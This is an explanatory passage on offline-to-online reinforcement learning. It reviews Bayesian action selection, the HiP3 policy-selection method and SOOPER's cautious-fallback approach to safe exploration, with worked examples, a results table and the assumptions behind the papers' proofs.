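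*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent choose each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. Suppose a patch scores 0.60, and a rewrite has a 30% chance of scoring 0.90 and a 70% chance of scoring 0.30. A pessimistic agent always patches and never learns whether rewriting is better. An optimistic agent rewrites at once, for an expected score of 0.48. An agent that follows the rule rewrites 30% of the time, for an expected score of about 0.56 on the first try, and soon finds out which option is better.

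Hu and colleagues prove that, in a class of simplified tasks, this agent's expected total loss is at most proportional to

√(N/C + T) − √(N/C)

where N is the amount of offline data, C is larger when the data cover good behaviour poorly, and T is the number of online steps. If N/C is 10,000 and T is 100, the expression is about 0.5. Without any offline data, it would be 10. By contrast, a purely pessimistic agent's loss can keep growing in proportion to T, and a purely optimistic agent's first step can be very bad however much data it has. The rule still concerns average reward, so it would let an agent try an irreversible action 30% of the time if that action had a 30% chance of being best.

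Another approach is to train policies with different degrees of pessimism and choose among them later. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* proposes HiP3, a method that makes this choice at every step. A simple learning rule picks the policy with the highest predicted reward in the current state, after adding a bonus for policies seldom tried in similar states. Only the chosen policy then learns from the result.

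The table gives average scores on simulated walking tasks after 100,000 online steps. In the changed tasks, the gravity, friction, noise and rewards differed from those in the offline data.

| Method | Same tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| Model-based learning from scratch | 71.9 | 59.4 |

Cal-QL did worse than an agent with no offline training, and the difference was larger on the changed tasks. Pessimism may not be the only reason, because the other agent also learned a model of its environment, which Cal-QL does not do. Removing the pool of policies lowered HiP3's score on all 12 changed tasks.

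HiP3 still gets worse at the start of online training. Its selection rule is also based only on reward, so it could choose an optimistic policy in a state where a mistake would be dangerous.

### A pessimistic policy as a safety net

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that falls back on a cautious policy when exploring looks too risky. The cautious policy comes from offline data or a simulator and never changes, while a second policy explores and keeps learning. Harm counts as a *cost*, separate from the reward, and the designer sets a limit on the total cost.

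Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the agent takes this action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the sum is below the limit, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the cautious policy acts.

Suppose a car has a cost limit of 10 and has already used 4. Passing close to an obstacle and then handing control to the cautious policy has an estimated further cost of 3, plus an uncertainty penalty of 4. Ignoring discounting, the total is 11, which is over the limit, so the cautious policy drives. After more experience nearby, the penalty falls to 2 and the total to 9, so the car can try the closer route.

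The exploring policy trains in a learned model of the environment, where a simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have gone on to earn, rather than an arbitrary zero. It therefore gains by finding safe routes that do better than the cautious policy. During this training, the agent also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so uncertainty encourages exploration in simulation even though it restrains exploration in the real world.

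Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. Both results require a model whose uncertainty estimates cover its errors, and a cautious policy that is reliably safe from any state, including those that only the exploring policy would reach.

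SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated tasks where the environment differed from the one used to train the cautious policy. In another test, the cautious policy was trained on two million recorded steps with MOPO, a pessimistic method. SOOPER improved on that policy, stayed within the limit and outperformed three other methods.

Wendl and colleagues also ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repeated experiments, SOOPER learned to earn about twice the cautious policy's reward while staying within the cost limit throughout. In the main experiment, the cautious policy came from a simulator, so the result directly supports using a cautious fallback but only indirectly supports pessimistic offline training. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a similar design for robot arms, with a recovery policy that takes over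 when the main policy's next action looks unsafe.

SOOPER avoids the unlearning problem because new experience never overwrites the cautious policy. It can also limit harm from a badly specified reward, since the cost limit stays fixed no matter how much reward the agent could get by exceeding it. But the designer has to define the costs correctly, and the agent needs a safe fallback, which a coding agent halfway through moving a database may not have.
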